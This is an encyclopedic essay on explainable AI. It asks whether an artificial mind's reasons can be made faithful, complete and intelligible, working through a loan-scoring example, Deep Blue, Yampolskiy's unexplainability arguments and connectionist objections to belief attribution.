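# Can an Artificial Mind Be Built So That Its Reasons Are Explainable?

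## What an explanation of a machine's reasons has to deliver

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of computer science, with branches in philosophy and law, that studies how people can find out why a machine produced a given output. For much of the history of computing, the question hardly came up because programmers wrote the rules, and anyone who doubted a result could read them. Many of the systems that now screen loan applications, sort medical images and answer questions in everyday language acquired their behaviour by adjusting to huge numbers of examples, so they have no such rules to read. Some philosophers and engineers think this opacity is temporary and that nothing in principle prevents people from building an artificial mind whose reasons they can learn and check, but others doubt it. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as giving a machine's reasons and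 on what "in principle" means.

An explanation of a machine's decision has to be both accurate and intelligible. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the European Union's highest court, describes how a mobile telephone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract of €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment, the information the firm later gave the customer, including a score, showed a very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had classed the customer as not creditworthy. The account was easy to read but did not match the decision. The Court held that European data protection law confers a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". It added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would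 be concise and intelligible enough to count.

### The machines in question

A neural network is a long calculation whose details are learned from examples. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a picture, or codes for pieces of text), pass through layers of small computing units, and come out as other numbers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a factor called a weight and adds up the products. It then passes on a single number, its activation, often after a simple adjustment such as turning negative sums into zero. The weights are random before training. The training program compares the network's output with the desired output, works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error, shifts all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times across the examples.

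*What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained model using the example of a spam filter, a function that labels each email "spam" or "no spam". Many such functions exist, most of them useless, and training is a search for one that makes few errors. Nobody plans how the resulting function works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the same point by comparing networks to things that people grow rather than build.

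A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a chatbot's answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs. Many language models write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It is output like the rest of the text, and it also becomes input to later runs, so it can influence the answer. This does not mean that it describes what went on inside the network.

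*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) describes models with up to a trillion parameters, most of them weights, and gives two causes of their opacity. There are far too many calculations for anyone to follow, and the calculations have no easily understood meaning. These are separate problems, because a person with unlimited patience could work through every calculation and still not know what any of them were about.

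### Trace, mechanism and reason

A small example keeps the problems apart. A lender scores every applicant by the rule

score = 2 × income band − 3 × missed payments + years employed

and approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant in income band 4, with one missed payment and one year in her job, scores 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 and gets the loan.

The *trace* of this decision is the record of every number in the computation: the inputs 4, 1 and 1, the products 8 and 3, and the total 6. A *mechanism-level account* describes which parts of the system did what to produce the output. One step doubled the income band, another tripled the missed payments and subtracted the result, a third added the years, and a comparison with 5 determined the outcome. A *reason-level account* describes what the system took to be true, what it was aiming at, and how these led to the output. In this case, her income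 was high enough to outweigh one missed payment, by the standard of a lender that wants to be repaid. The aim here clearly belongs to the lender, but philosophers disagree about whether a trained network can have aims or reasons of its own.

With three inputs, anyone who has one of the accounts can work out the others. Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network of a million weights, trained until it gives the same decision for every applicant. The trace of a single decision now contains about a million multiplications, and none of them is labeled "missed payments". The trace is complete and exact, so anyone can rerun the network and get the same numbers. But it doesn't show whether a second missed payment would have led the lender to refuse the loan, because it covers only the run that took place. It also doesn't separate the numbers that affected the decision from the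 others computed in the same run. For a network of a trillion weights that uses each weight once per word, the trace of a 500-word page would contain about 500 trillion multiplications and have the same gaps.

Adding the weights to the trace fills the gaps in a sense, since anyone who has the weights can run any case. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider the extreme version, in which the user receives the entire model and its training data. They write that this might be a complete explanation, but that no human recipient could comprehend it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a strange paradox that researchers know everything about a network at its lowest level, to any precision they like, and do not understand it. They explain this using three levels at which, according to the vision scientist David Marr (1982), one can study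 an information-processing machine: what it computes and why, what procedure and representations it uses, and what physical form it takes. The trace belongs to the lowest level, while a mechanism-level account is a claim about the procedure. A reason-level account belongs mostly to the top level, though it also has to include what the system represented in the case at hand.

A mechanism-level explanation can serve as evidence for or against a reason-level one, even if it never replaces it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work of philosophy, argues that looking for explanations in a network's computational structure is a mistake and will never arrive at reasons, since people have always explained and justified their actions without knowing anything about their neurons. That premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is too strong, because giving a reason is different from checking it.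 The Austrian customer received just the kind of information that people exchange about creditworthiness, and to show that it was false, someone had to find out what the profiling had done.

Researchers also have a fairly exact idea of what a mechanistic explanation should contain. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), it identifies the component parts, the causal interactions between them, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. To find out what a part contributes, researchers alter it and observe the result. The bluntest form of this is ablation, which means switching the part off entirely.

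### Faithful: change the reason and watch the output

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what produced the output. The test is to change the named reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes.

Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she got her loan because she has a job. This sounds right, since lenders care about employment. But if her years of employment were zero, she would still score 5 and get the loan. If she instead had a second missed payment, she would score 3 and be refused. Her approval therefore depended on her payment record, not her job. The same explanation can be faithful for someone else. Another applicant in band 4, with two missed payments and three years of work, also scores 5. Without those three years he would score 2, so "he has a job" is a faithful explanation of his approval.

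The test can miss a reason when another reason is enough to produce the same decision. A third applicant, in income band 4 with no missed payments and five years at work, scores 13. Setting the years to zero leaves 8 points, and setting the income band to zero instead leaves 5. The applicant is still approved in both cases, so a tester who changes one input at a time would conclude that neither income nor employment affected the decision. Setting both to zero brings the score to zero. To find such reasons, the tester has to change inputs in combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

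An explanation can be faithful to a model's outputs alone or also to the steps that produce them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the first behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. If the lender's computer did no arithmetic and instead looked up each applicant in an enormous table, the scoring rule would predict every decision in the table but misdescribe how the machine reached it. That need not matter to the applicant, but it matters to an engineer who wants to know what happens to someone in an income band missing from the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite a case from research on small networks in which two teams analysed the same task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms.

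Tests on the inner parts of a network also need care because, as *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) warns, an incomplete mechanism can give people a false sense of understanding. The paper points to work on how language models recall facts. Researchers could locate the part of a model that carried a fact, but changing that part was not necessarily an effective way to change the fact.

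Many explanations are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces them after the system is built or after it makes a decision. The philosophers Durán and Jongsma argue that such a method would itself need to be transparent, as would whatever was used to justify it, and so on without end. Buijsman sees no such regress. For example, a method may search for the smallest change in the input that flips the output. Running the system on the changed input shows whether the method is right about the system, so testing its faithfulness doesn't require a second explanation.

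### Complete enough: predict the next case

"She got the loan because she is in income band 4" passes the test that "she has a job" failed, because in band 3 she would have scored 4 and the lender would have refused her. But the explanation is incomplete. Her neighbour is also in band 4 and has also spent one year at work, so someone relying on the explanation would expect the lender to approve him or her too. The neighbour has missed two payments, however, and scores only 3. The explanation gives a real reason but omits her payment record, which matters just as much.

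A *complete* explanation leaves out nothing that affects the behaviour it covers, and we test it by using it to predict new outputs. "Band 4 and no more than one missed payment" passes this test for the applicants it describes, because those two facts guarantee at least 8 − 3 = 5 points however long the applicant has worked. They are a sufficient reason, a set of input facts that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. The explanation doesn't cover people in band 3, so it captures only part of the rule. Whether that part is enough depends on what someone wants the explanation for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour.

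Researchers have turned the prediction test into a standard experiment called counterfactual simulatability, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes. A predictor, human or machine, sees a question, the model's answer, and a changed version of the question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed version. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation of its original answer. Only the improvement between the two guesses counts in the explanation's favor. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also requires this comparison, and the loan rule shows why. Anyone who knows a little about lending will guess that missed payments count against an applicant. If such a person predicts 85 decisions in 100 correctly without an explanation and 87 with one, the explanation accounts for only two of the correct predictions.

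Early studies used people as predictors. Newer ones usually use other language models, which are cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these predictors can bypass the explanation. An explanation can also make predictions worse, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found for models that gave confident, specific and often wrong accounts of what would have changed their answers.

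Prediction and faithfulness are overlapping but different demands. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines faithfulness as consistency with the model's decision process, and treats successful prediction by people or language models as a special case of it. This gives prediction too much credit, since the lender's lookup table can predict decisions without showing how they were made. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs the model to meet each demand separately. The model's written reasoning should reflect how it relies on each relevant piece of information, and should include every factor that matters for predicting its answers to very similar questions.

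### Understandable: give it to someone who needs it

For the loan, the formula is a short, complete explanation, but much of the public would struggle to use it. An explanation is understandable to an audience if it lets them do something they could not do before, so the test is to have people use it. Asking whether they find it clear does not test this, because an explanation like "she has a job" can be perfectly clear without helping them do anything new.

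The neighbour whom the lender refused with a score of 3 can't act on that number alone. If the lender tells him that one income band more, or two more years in his job, would have raised his score to 5, he can plan, and he can object if the lender has his income band wrong. The Court of Justice similarly suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

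People need different things from an explanation, but they often ask for them in the same words. Renftle and colleagues imagine a curious user, Alice, whose filter has marked an email as spam. She might ask why the filter classified this email as spam, how it tells spam from other mail in general, or what distinguishes spam from normal email, which is mostly a question about email rather than the filter. Renftle and colleagues argue that current explanation methods can answer only questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. "Missed payments" is such an attribute, but a neuron's activation isn't unless somebody finds out what it stands for. They add that representing a model this way can be trivial, difficult or impossible, depending on the application.

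Making an explanation easier to understand tends to make it less complete. According to Mattioli and colleagues, an explanation that people can follow has to be reductive and only approximately correct. How much must be lost is partly a mathematical question, and there are proofs about the length of faithful explanations. But understanding depends on more than length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but does not obviously help anyone understand it.

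### What 500 clean cases can establish

The change test and the prediction test both check individual cases, which limits what they can show. Suppose the lender's network is a black box, and an auditor proposes that it approves everyone in band 4 or above with at most one missed payment. She draws 500 such applicants at random and finds that the network approved all of them. The explanation could still be wrong for some fraction of the applicants she didn't draw.

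If the true rate of exceptions is *p*, the chance that 500 random cases contain none is (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/500, or 0.6%. So the auditor can claim with 95% confidence only that exceptions make up no more than about 0.6% of such cases. That would allow up to about 6,000 exceptions in a million decisions. Medical researchers call this calculation the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drugs, that detecting no cases of a harm does not show that the treatment never causes it. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million cases without an exception.

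Suppose the network does have an exception and refuses applicants from one small district, who make up one in a thousand of the cases in question. A sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of including nobody from that district. The auditor would then probably approve the explanation, and the lender would refuse a thousand people in every million for a reason the explanation leaves out. The bound is looser still for small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, so if 50 of the 500 applicants are over 65, their exception rate could be as high as 6%. All of this assumes that future cases will resemble the sample, which they won't if someone is looking for the exception in order to exploit it.

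The written rule avoids these problems. Band 4 gives at least 8 points, one missed payment takes away 3, and years of employment are never negative, so every applicant the explanation covers scores 5 or more, even in cases nobody has tested. Systems whose workings people can read are attractive because they allow this kind of proof, so it matters a great deal whether a capable system could be one of them.

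### Three things "in principle" can mean

The claim that nothing in principle prevents explainable artificial minds can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for one reading may not support another.

On the weakest reading, the claim that such a mind can be built means only that nothing in logic, mathematics or the meaning of the word "reason" rules it out. Buijsman remarks that nobody has found tools that truly explain black-box algorithms, but that this alone is not enough reason to think transparency impossible. How interesting the claim is depends on what counts as an explanation. Every program on a digital computer has a trace of the steps it executes, so if a trace were enough, the claim would be true of all of them.

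A more demanding reading requires that people could understand the explanation. Mattioli and colleagues allow for explanations that are knowable in principle but too complex for humans. A mind with only such explanations would satisfy the weak reading and fail this one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that this does not happen the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both forms as conjectures, without arguing that either is true, and leave it to others to define the class.

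On the remaining reading, the question is whether people could build an explainable mind without giving up more performance than they can accept. Suppose 4% of loans default under the lender's written rule and 3% default under an opaque network. The rule meets every demand set out above, but the lender may well still choose the network. Mattioli and colleagues describe this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as often claimed and often contested, and they accept that accurate interpretable models may be feasible. But they add that a complete explanation of even such a model would usually be beyond human understanding.

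## The argument that nothing in principle stands in the way

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that people could come to understand how a mind works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI to alchemy and ask whether a "chemistry" of AI is possible. They answer that intelligence can be understood in principle, and they don't think the question is especially hard. A shorter page in the same resources, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, begins with the answer "Probably".

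They give four reasons. First, claims that something is unknowable have a very poor record in science. Second, intelligence shows regularities, which suggests underlying principles. Third, human thought has structure that nobody has described yet but that looks describable. Fourth, researchers already understand part of how intelligence works.

This argument can seem to prove more than it does because three conclusions are easily confused: that intelligence has general principles, that people could build some capable mind whose reasons they can learn and check, and that people can explain the minds companies are training now. An explainable mind doesn't require general principles, because engineers might assemble a capable one from a thousand readable tools that have nothing in common. Intelligence could also have general principles even if every system that used them were too intricate for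 anyone to follow.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that general principles exist, and they are openly doubtful about today's systems. They write that it is "not entirely clear that there could exist a complete and short description" of how large language models work. A model is so big that the machinery behind one behaviour might occur in a thousand different places, and knowing how its layers are arranged doesn't reveal what the individual weights do. They say ChatGPT could still be hard to understand after decades of study, though that wouldn't make understanding it impossible. They conclude that scaling up something like ChatGPT to superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, would be a very bad idea.

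### Is the record of science a fair sample?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is vitalism, the belief that physics and chemistry could never account for living things. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to the idea of a "vital principle". Biochemists have since explained much of what the vitalists thought was inexplicable. Yudkowsky and Soares think people keep making the same mistake of concluding that what is mysterious now always will be.

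This record is a biased sample. Each question scientists answer counts permanently against the pessimists, but the ones they haven't answered are treated as merely unfinished, however old they are. Only a proof that something can't be known would show the pessimists right, and mathematicians have found several. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of claimed limits, many of them proven. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. Gregory Chaitin found a similar limit for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. For any fixed set of axioms, there is a length such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that any particular string requires a longer program. Someone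 who has a short description of some data may therefore be unable to prove that no shorter one exists.

None of these theorems rules out understanding a particular mind. Rice's theorem rules out a single method for proving what every program does, but it is still possible to prove what the lender's scoring rule does. The theorems do show that it is sometimes correct to call something unknowable in principle. The history of science is better evidence that people can understand a natural phenomenon than that they can answer every question about a program.

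### Regularity and the single decision

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence, like fire, can be understood. Long before chemistry, people could have guessed that fire was understandable, because it burned in similar ways in many places. Last week's winning lottery numbers, by contrast, have no pattern to find. As evidence that intelligence is like fire, they note that more or less the same genes that let people chip handaxes also produced the brains that invented nuclear reactors. If neuroscientists had found that each skill needed its own specialised brain area, they would accept that there might be no deep principles behind intelligence.

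This is good evidence that something compact lies behind general ability. But the compact part could be how a mind learns, while what it has learned is vast. In neural networks, the core of the training procedure fits on a page, but a trillion weights, printed 500 to a page in 400-page books, would fill five million books. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) predicts a theory of the compact part, a "mechanics" of the learning process. Its evidence includes simplified networks whose learning researchers can describe fully with simple mathematics, and the behaviour of networks as their width or depth goes to infinity. Such a theory could be a great success and still not explain why a particular network rejected a particular applicant.

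Some signs suggest that what networks learn can be compact too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network for a long time seems only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list of examples with a shorter general method. The same paper calls the study of networks' inner workings "pre-paradigmatic", because the field has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them.

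A general method still doesn't guarantee a short explanation of each decision, as Yudkowsky and Soares's own comparison with a burning log illustrates. They write that people may never be able to look at a log and tell which fragment will become the first ember to float off to the west. Yet people know what fire is and can make it and use it. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that messy details make a general science impossible. It is much less help to a refused loan applicant who wants to know whether her missed payment made the difference. Like the question about the ember, hers is about a single outcome, and the answer depends on the weights that training happened to give this particular network.

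### What people know about minds so far

Yudkowsky and Soares think there must be a useful level of description between single neurons, which scientists can say a lot about, and everyday explanations, such as that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice. They point out that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of brains, and that some people with amnesia tell the same joke several times, word for word. A good account of the brain would resemble an engineer's account of a car's differential, the gears that let the left and right wheels turn at different speeds. The engineer's account predicts very precisely how the gears turn when they mesh, and it plainly doesn't cover what happens when the teeth wear down.

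A mother's predictions show that behaviour has patterns, but she can make them without knowing the mechanism. The joke is stronger evidence, because if it comes out the same despite small changes in the patient's surroundings, an explanation can leave those changes out. The explanation may still be long, however. A network may give the same answer to thousands of slightly different pictures of a cat and still use millions of weights each time.

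Complete information about a brain might not be enough to understand it, since researchers already have complete information about artificial networks and still struggle to understand them. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes an encouraging case, a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose activity always stays within six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe its state. But the pattern of connections forces this result, and the network is linear, which makes it far easier to analyse than a brain or a language model.

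In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can perfectly model or emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that doing so is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, which leaves other kinds of theory open. His reply is enough to defend the claim that such a model is logically possible, but it doesn't establish that people could understand one.

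Yudkowsky and Soares say that existing progress is the main reason for their confidence, and one of their examples is the choice between hypotheses. Minimum message length is a method that shows why the equations that govern electricity are a simpler hypothesis than "My neighbor is a witch; she did it!", even though the witch sounds simpler. It adds the length of the hypothesis to the length of whatever one must still write down to recover the data. Suppose the data are 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. The witch could have produced any digits, so someone who blames her still has to write out all 1,000. The hypothesis "Start with 0 and alternate" is short and leaves nothing more to write.

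Solomonoff induction takes this idea to its limit by considering every program that could have produced the data and giving shorter programs more weight. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, calls it powerful and highly elegant but points out that no computer can carry it out. He asks whether a method that a computer can run might be equally elegant, and proves that a very powerful one can't be simple. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence it always gets wrong by writing the opposite of each prediction. This sequence is hardly more complex than the program, since generating it takes only the program and an instruction to flip its answers. A program that can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n* or more.

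Legg's theorem is less damaging than it sounds. A mind can be useful without being able to predict every sequence up to some complexity, including those that someone constructs to defeat it. People can also understand long descriptions, such as a 500-page textbook, which contains millions of bits. But the theorem does mean that an elegant theory of ideal reasoning does not guarantee an elegant working mind.

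Yudkowsky and Soares report small successes in explaining actual networks. In the 1980s, researchers sometimes printed out all the weights of a malfunctioning network and studied them until they found the fault. More recently, people have worked out how a small network does addition, and have found that some language models claim 9.11 is greater than 9.9 because they treat the numbers as dates. But nobody knows exactly why language models make the chess moves they do.

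### Deep Blue, and what it means to explain a move

Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of a capable machine that people understand also comes from chess. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the 1997 rematch 3½ to 2½, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. IBM's web page *Deep Blue* gives the computer's speed as 200 million positions per second. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its code by hand, so they can look at any part and see what it does.

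The program searches by trying its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to a certain depth. It scores the positions at the end and picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well. Suppose move A allows two replies, worth +3 and −1 to the program, while both replies to move B are worth +1. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth −1, so the program plays B. A short and faithful explanation of that choice is that A allows a reply worth −1 and B doesn't.

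The real searches were much larger. In Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview for *Scientific American* three weeks after the 1996 match, an IBM publicist suggested that the team explain some of the machine's moves. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, answered that this was hard because each move was "a 20 billion move search, or something like that". The machine printed only the principal line, the sequence of best moves for both sides. Checking 20 billion positions at one per second would take a person more than 600 years.

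*The Independent* reported that at move 36 of the second game between Deep Blue and Kasparov in 1997, grandmasters in the audience expected Deep Blue to advance its queen and win pawns. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved its bishop to e4, which left Kasparov without counterplay. *Deep Blue's cheating move*, a ChessBase article, credits the grandmaster John Nunn with a reason that any chess player can follow: White avoids giving Black time to push a pawn to e4 and strike back.

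This explains why the move was good, which may not be why Deep Blue made it. ChessBase notes that the queen move would also have worked if White had followed it with the same bishop move, so Nunn's reason doesn't explain why Deep Blue exchanged pawns instead. The obvious test is to alter the position so that Black can't push the pawn, and see whether the machine still exchanges pawns. The test would need repeated runs, since Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the builders, told Horgan that the machine might behave differently when it faced the same position again, because many processors searched in parallel. IBM retired Deep Blue after the rematch, so nobody can run the test on the original machine.

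People can also mistake a fault for a reason. By one account, a bug made Deep Blue resort to a fail-safe for its 44th move in the first game of its rematch with Kasparov, who attributed the move to superior intelligence.

Someone who knows Deep Blue's principles can explain the pawn exchange by saying that it had the best score after the search, but that explanation fits nearly every move Deep Blue ever made. Proving by listing continuations that a move guarantees a certain score twelve half-moves ahead requires an answer to every possible reply. The opponent replies six times in that sequence, and with 35 legal moves each time, a typical number in chess, the proof has 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. But if a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves and the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the whole proof is a single line of 23 half-moves. With two replies each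 time, it is at most 2,048 lines. So the same fully understood machine could make one move with a complete explanation that fits on a page and another for which nobody has such an explanation. Deep Blue is good evidence that people can understand a capable system's principles, but it doesn't show that they can give a short and complete reason for each of its decisions.

### Yampolskiy's denial

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that for certain decisions of a superintelligent system, no explanation can be both "100% accurate" and comprehensible to people. He exempts simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program. He repeated the claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies discussed his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) at a seminar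 in 2025.

The argument that certain AI decisions cannot be explained depends heavily on requiring complete accuracy. An explanation that is right in all but one case in a million fails that standard. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, suggests that requiring full transparency from AI systems before scientists trust their outputs may be too demanding. The claim about "certain decisions" could also be true even if almost all decisions had good explanations.

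Several of Yampolskiy's arguments would apply to any mind, including one based on counting. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without loss. The same holds at every length. Yampolskiy reasons that a number can encode any decision together with the data and the model behind it, and that some numbers can't be compressed. It doesn't follow that any decision a real mind makes is among them. Most possible arrangements of pixels are noise that can't be compressed, yet ordinary photographs compress well. An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best one. That may be true, but it is a drawback of an explainable mind, and in raising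 it he assumes that people could build one.

He also quotes his earlier argument that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and so can never fully understand a mind with many more. But a mechanical counter with enough digits has more states than any brain, and a child can learn how it works. He also cites split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. These patients often invent explanations for what they have just done, which he takes as support for a limit on all sufficiently complex intelligences. But human brains are a narrow sample of possible minds. The experimenters also knew the real cause of what the patients did, so they could tell that the explanations were invented and could explain what the patients couldn't.

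Some arguments apply to any mind far more capable than ours, whether or not it is a neural network. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to simplify its explanations for us, as adults do when they tell a five-year-old where babies come from. He predicts that people won't be able to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against each other and don't measure how difficult a concept is. He also draws an analogy with simple computing devices, where one with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long texts, but one with unlimited memory can. Yampolskiy concedes that people could in theory follow a superintelligence's explanations, given infinite time. The remaining obstacle is limited human time and memory, which is a serious reason to doubt that people will actually understand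 such a mind, but not to doubt that an explanation exists.

Yampolskiy also intends his argument from mathematical proof to apply to every kind of mind. An ideal explanation, he writes, is a proof that the decision was correct, and proofs can be too long for anyone to check. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But explaining why a system made a decision doesn't require proving that the decision was correct. If a lender refuses someone because a clerk typed in the wrong income, the refusal is easy to explain even though it can't be proved correct. Gödel's theorem also doesn't rule out a proof that a program made a particular decision, because the finite record of the run proves that the program gives that output for that input. Brcic and Yampolskiy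 mark his claims of unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven, and note that both rest on treating an explanation as a proof. They count a separate incomprehensibility result as proven, but it equates comprehending something with producing a proof.

The argument from large trained networks is harder to dismiss. A network's decision depends on billions of weights, so a complete report of them is a copy of the model, and anything shorter leaves something out. Yampolskiy imagines a mortgage system that uses 100 facts about an applicant and explains its decision by citing the one or two most important. He says such an explanation can't be accurate, because the other facts contributed too. He extends the argument to superintelligent systems of other designs by asserting, without showing why, that their decisions would be about as complex.

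Even for networks, the conclusion doesn't follow from the number of factors alone. Years of employment add to every score under the lender's rule, yet an applicant in band 4 with no more than one missed payment is approved however long they have been employed. Two facts out of 100 can likewise explain a network's decision exactly if they fix it whatever the other 98 are. Whether they do depends on the network, and theorems about the length of faithful explanations bear on how often to expect such short ones. If the computation behind a decision is spread over a thousand places, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear it may be in language models, a short sufficient reason could still exist, but finding it and proving that it holds would be much harder than for the lender's rule.

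## Whether a neural network has reasons to explain

A sufficient reason is a fact about a system's inputs, but people who ask for somebody's reasons usually want to know what that person believed and wanted. If a trained network has no beliefs or aims, even in a thin sense, a reason-level account of it would be fiction, however good the method that produced it.

In the standard analysis, which the philosopher Donald Davidson gave in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), a reason for an act is a belief paired with a desire or other favourable attitude. For example, a loan officer approves an application because she wants the bank to get its money back and believes that the applicant will repay. This belief and desire justify the approval, in the sense that they show what seemed good about it to her, and they also cause it. Davidson needed the causal condition because people can have a reason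 for doing something but do it for a different reason.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail, which she can do there, and to talk to her research assistant, who she believes is there. Either reason would justify the trip, but we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which of them made her go. Perhaps the e-mail played no part, although it would have brought her in if she had not wanted to see the assistant. The answer depends on what went on inside Alice, and taking away one reason and watching what she does won't settle it, just as changing one input at a time missed the reasons for approving the applicant who scored 13.

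According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view is that reasons are causes. Some philosophers deny this and hold that an explanation by reasons only shows why the act made sense to the agent. The causal view is the one that matters for checking explanations, because an explanation can make sense of a decision and still be false.

### Sixteen sentences in 73 numbers

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense takes beliefs to be separate from each other, to have contents, and to cause behaviour and further beliefs. They call these assumptions propositional modularity. Common sense allows, for example, that Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. It also allows us to ask how Inspector Clouseau worked out that the butler was lying when he claimed to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning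 train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and he could have used either belief, or both, to reach his conclusion.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network, and they argue that such questions don't apply to it. It has 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They coded each sentence as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. The training set had ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins". Training stopped once the network's output was consistently above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

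Everything the network learned is in its 68 connection weights and five biases, which are constants added to the units' sums. None of these 73 numbers is the belief that dogs have fur. Two input units are on only for dogs, but the network uses the eight weights leading from them for all six dog sentences, including the false ones. It uses the four weights leading to the output unit for every answer.

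The researchers trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, which stores each sentence as a labelled point in a diagram, the extra sentence would add one point and its links. The new network differed from the original in many places throughout, and no set of these differences could be singled out as the new belief.

The argument is that a belief can explain one output and not another only if it can be active in some episodes and idle in others. In this network, whatever stores one sentence also stores the rest. So there is no fact about which belief produced an answer, and even a complete trace would not reveal one. A person who had never thought about whether cats have legs might infer that they do from their paws, or from their likeness to dogs. If the argument is right, it makes no sense to ask which of these inferences the network made.

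Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like their network, beliefs will turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that physicists once thought was heat. They don't claim that memory does work this way. Their argument applies only to networks whose information is widely spread out and whose hidden units have no clear meaning of their own, and only when the network is a theory of thinking itself rather than of the mechanism that carries it out.

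### Spread out, but perhaps separable

Critics replied that a network might store its sentences separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but leave it to the critics to show that one is likely to exist.

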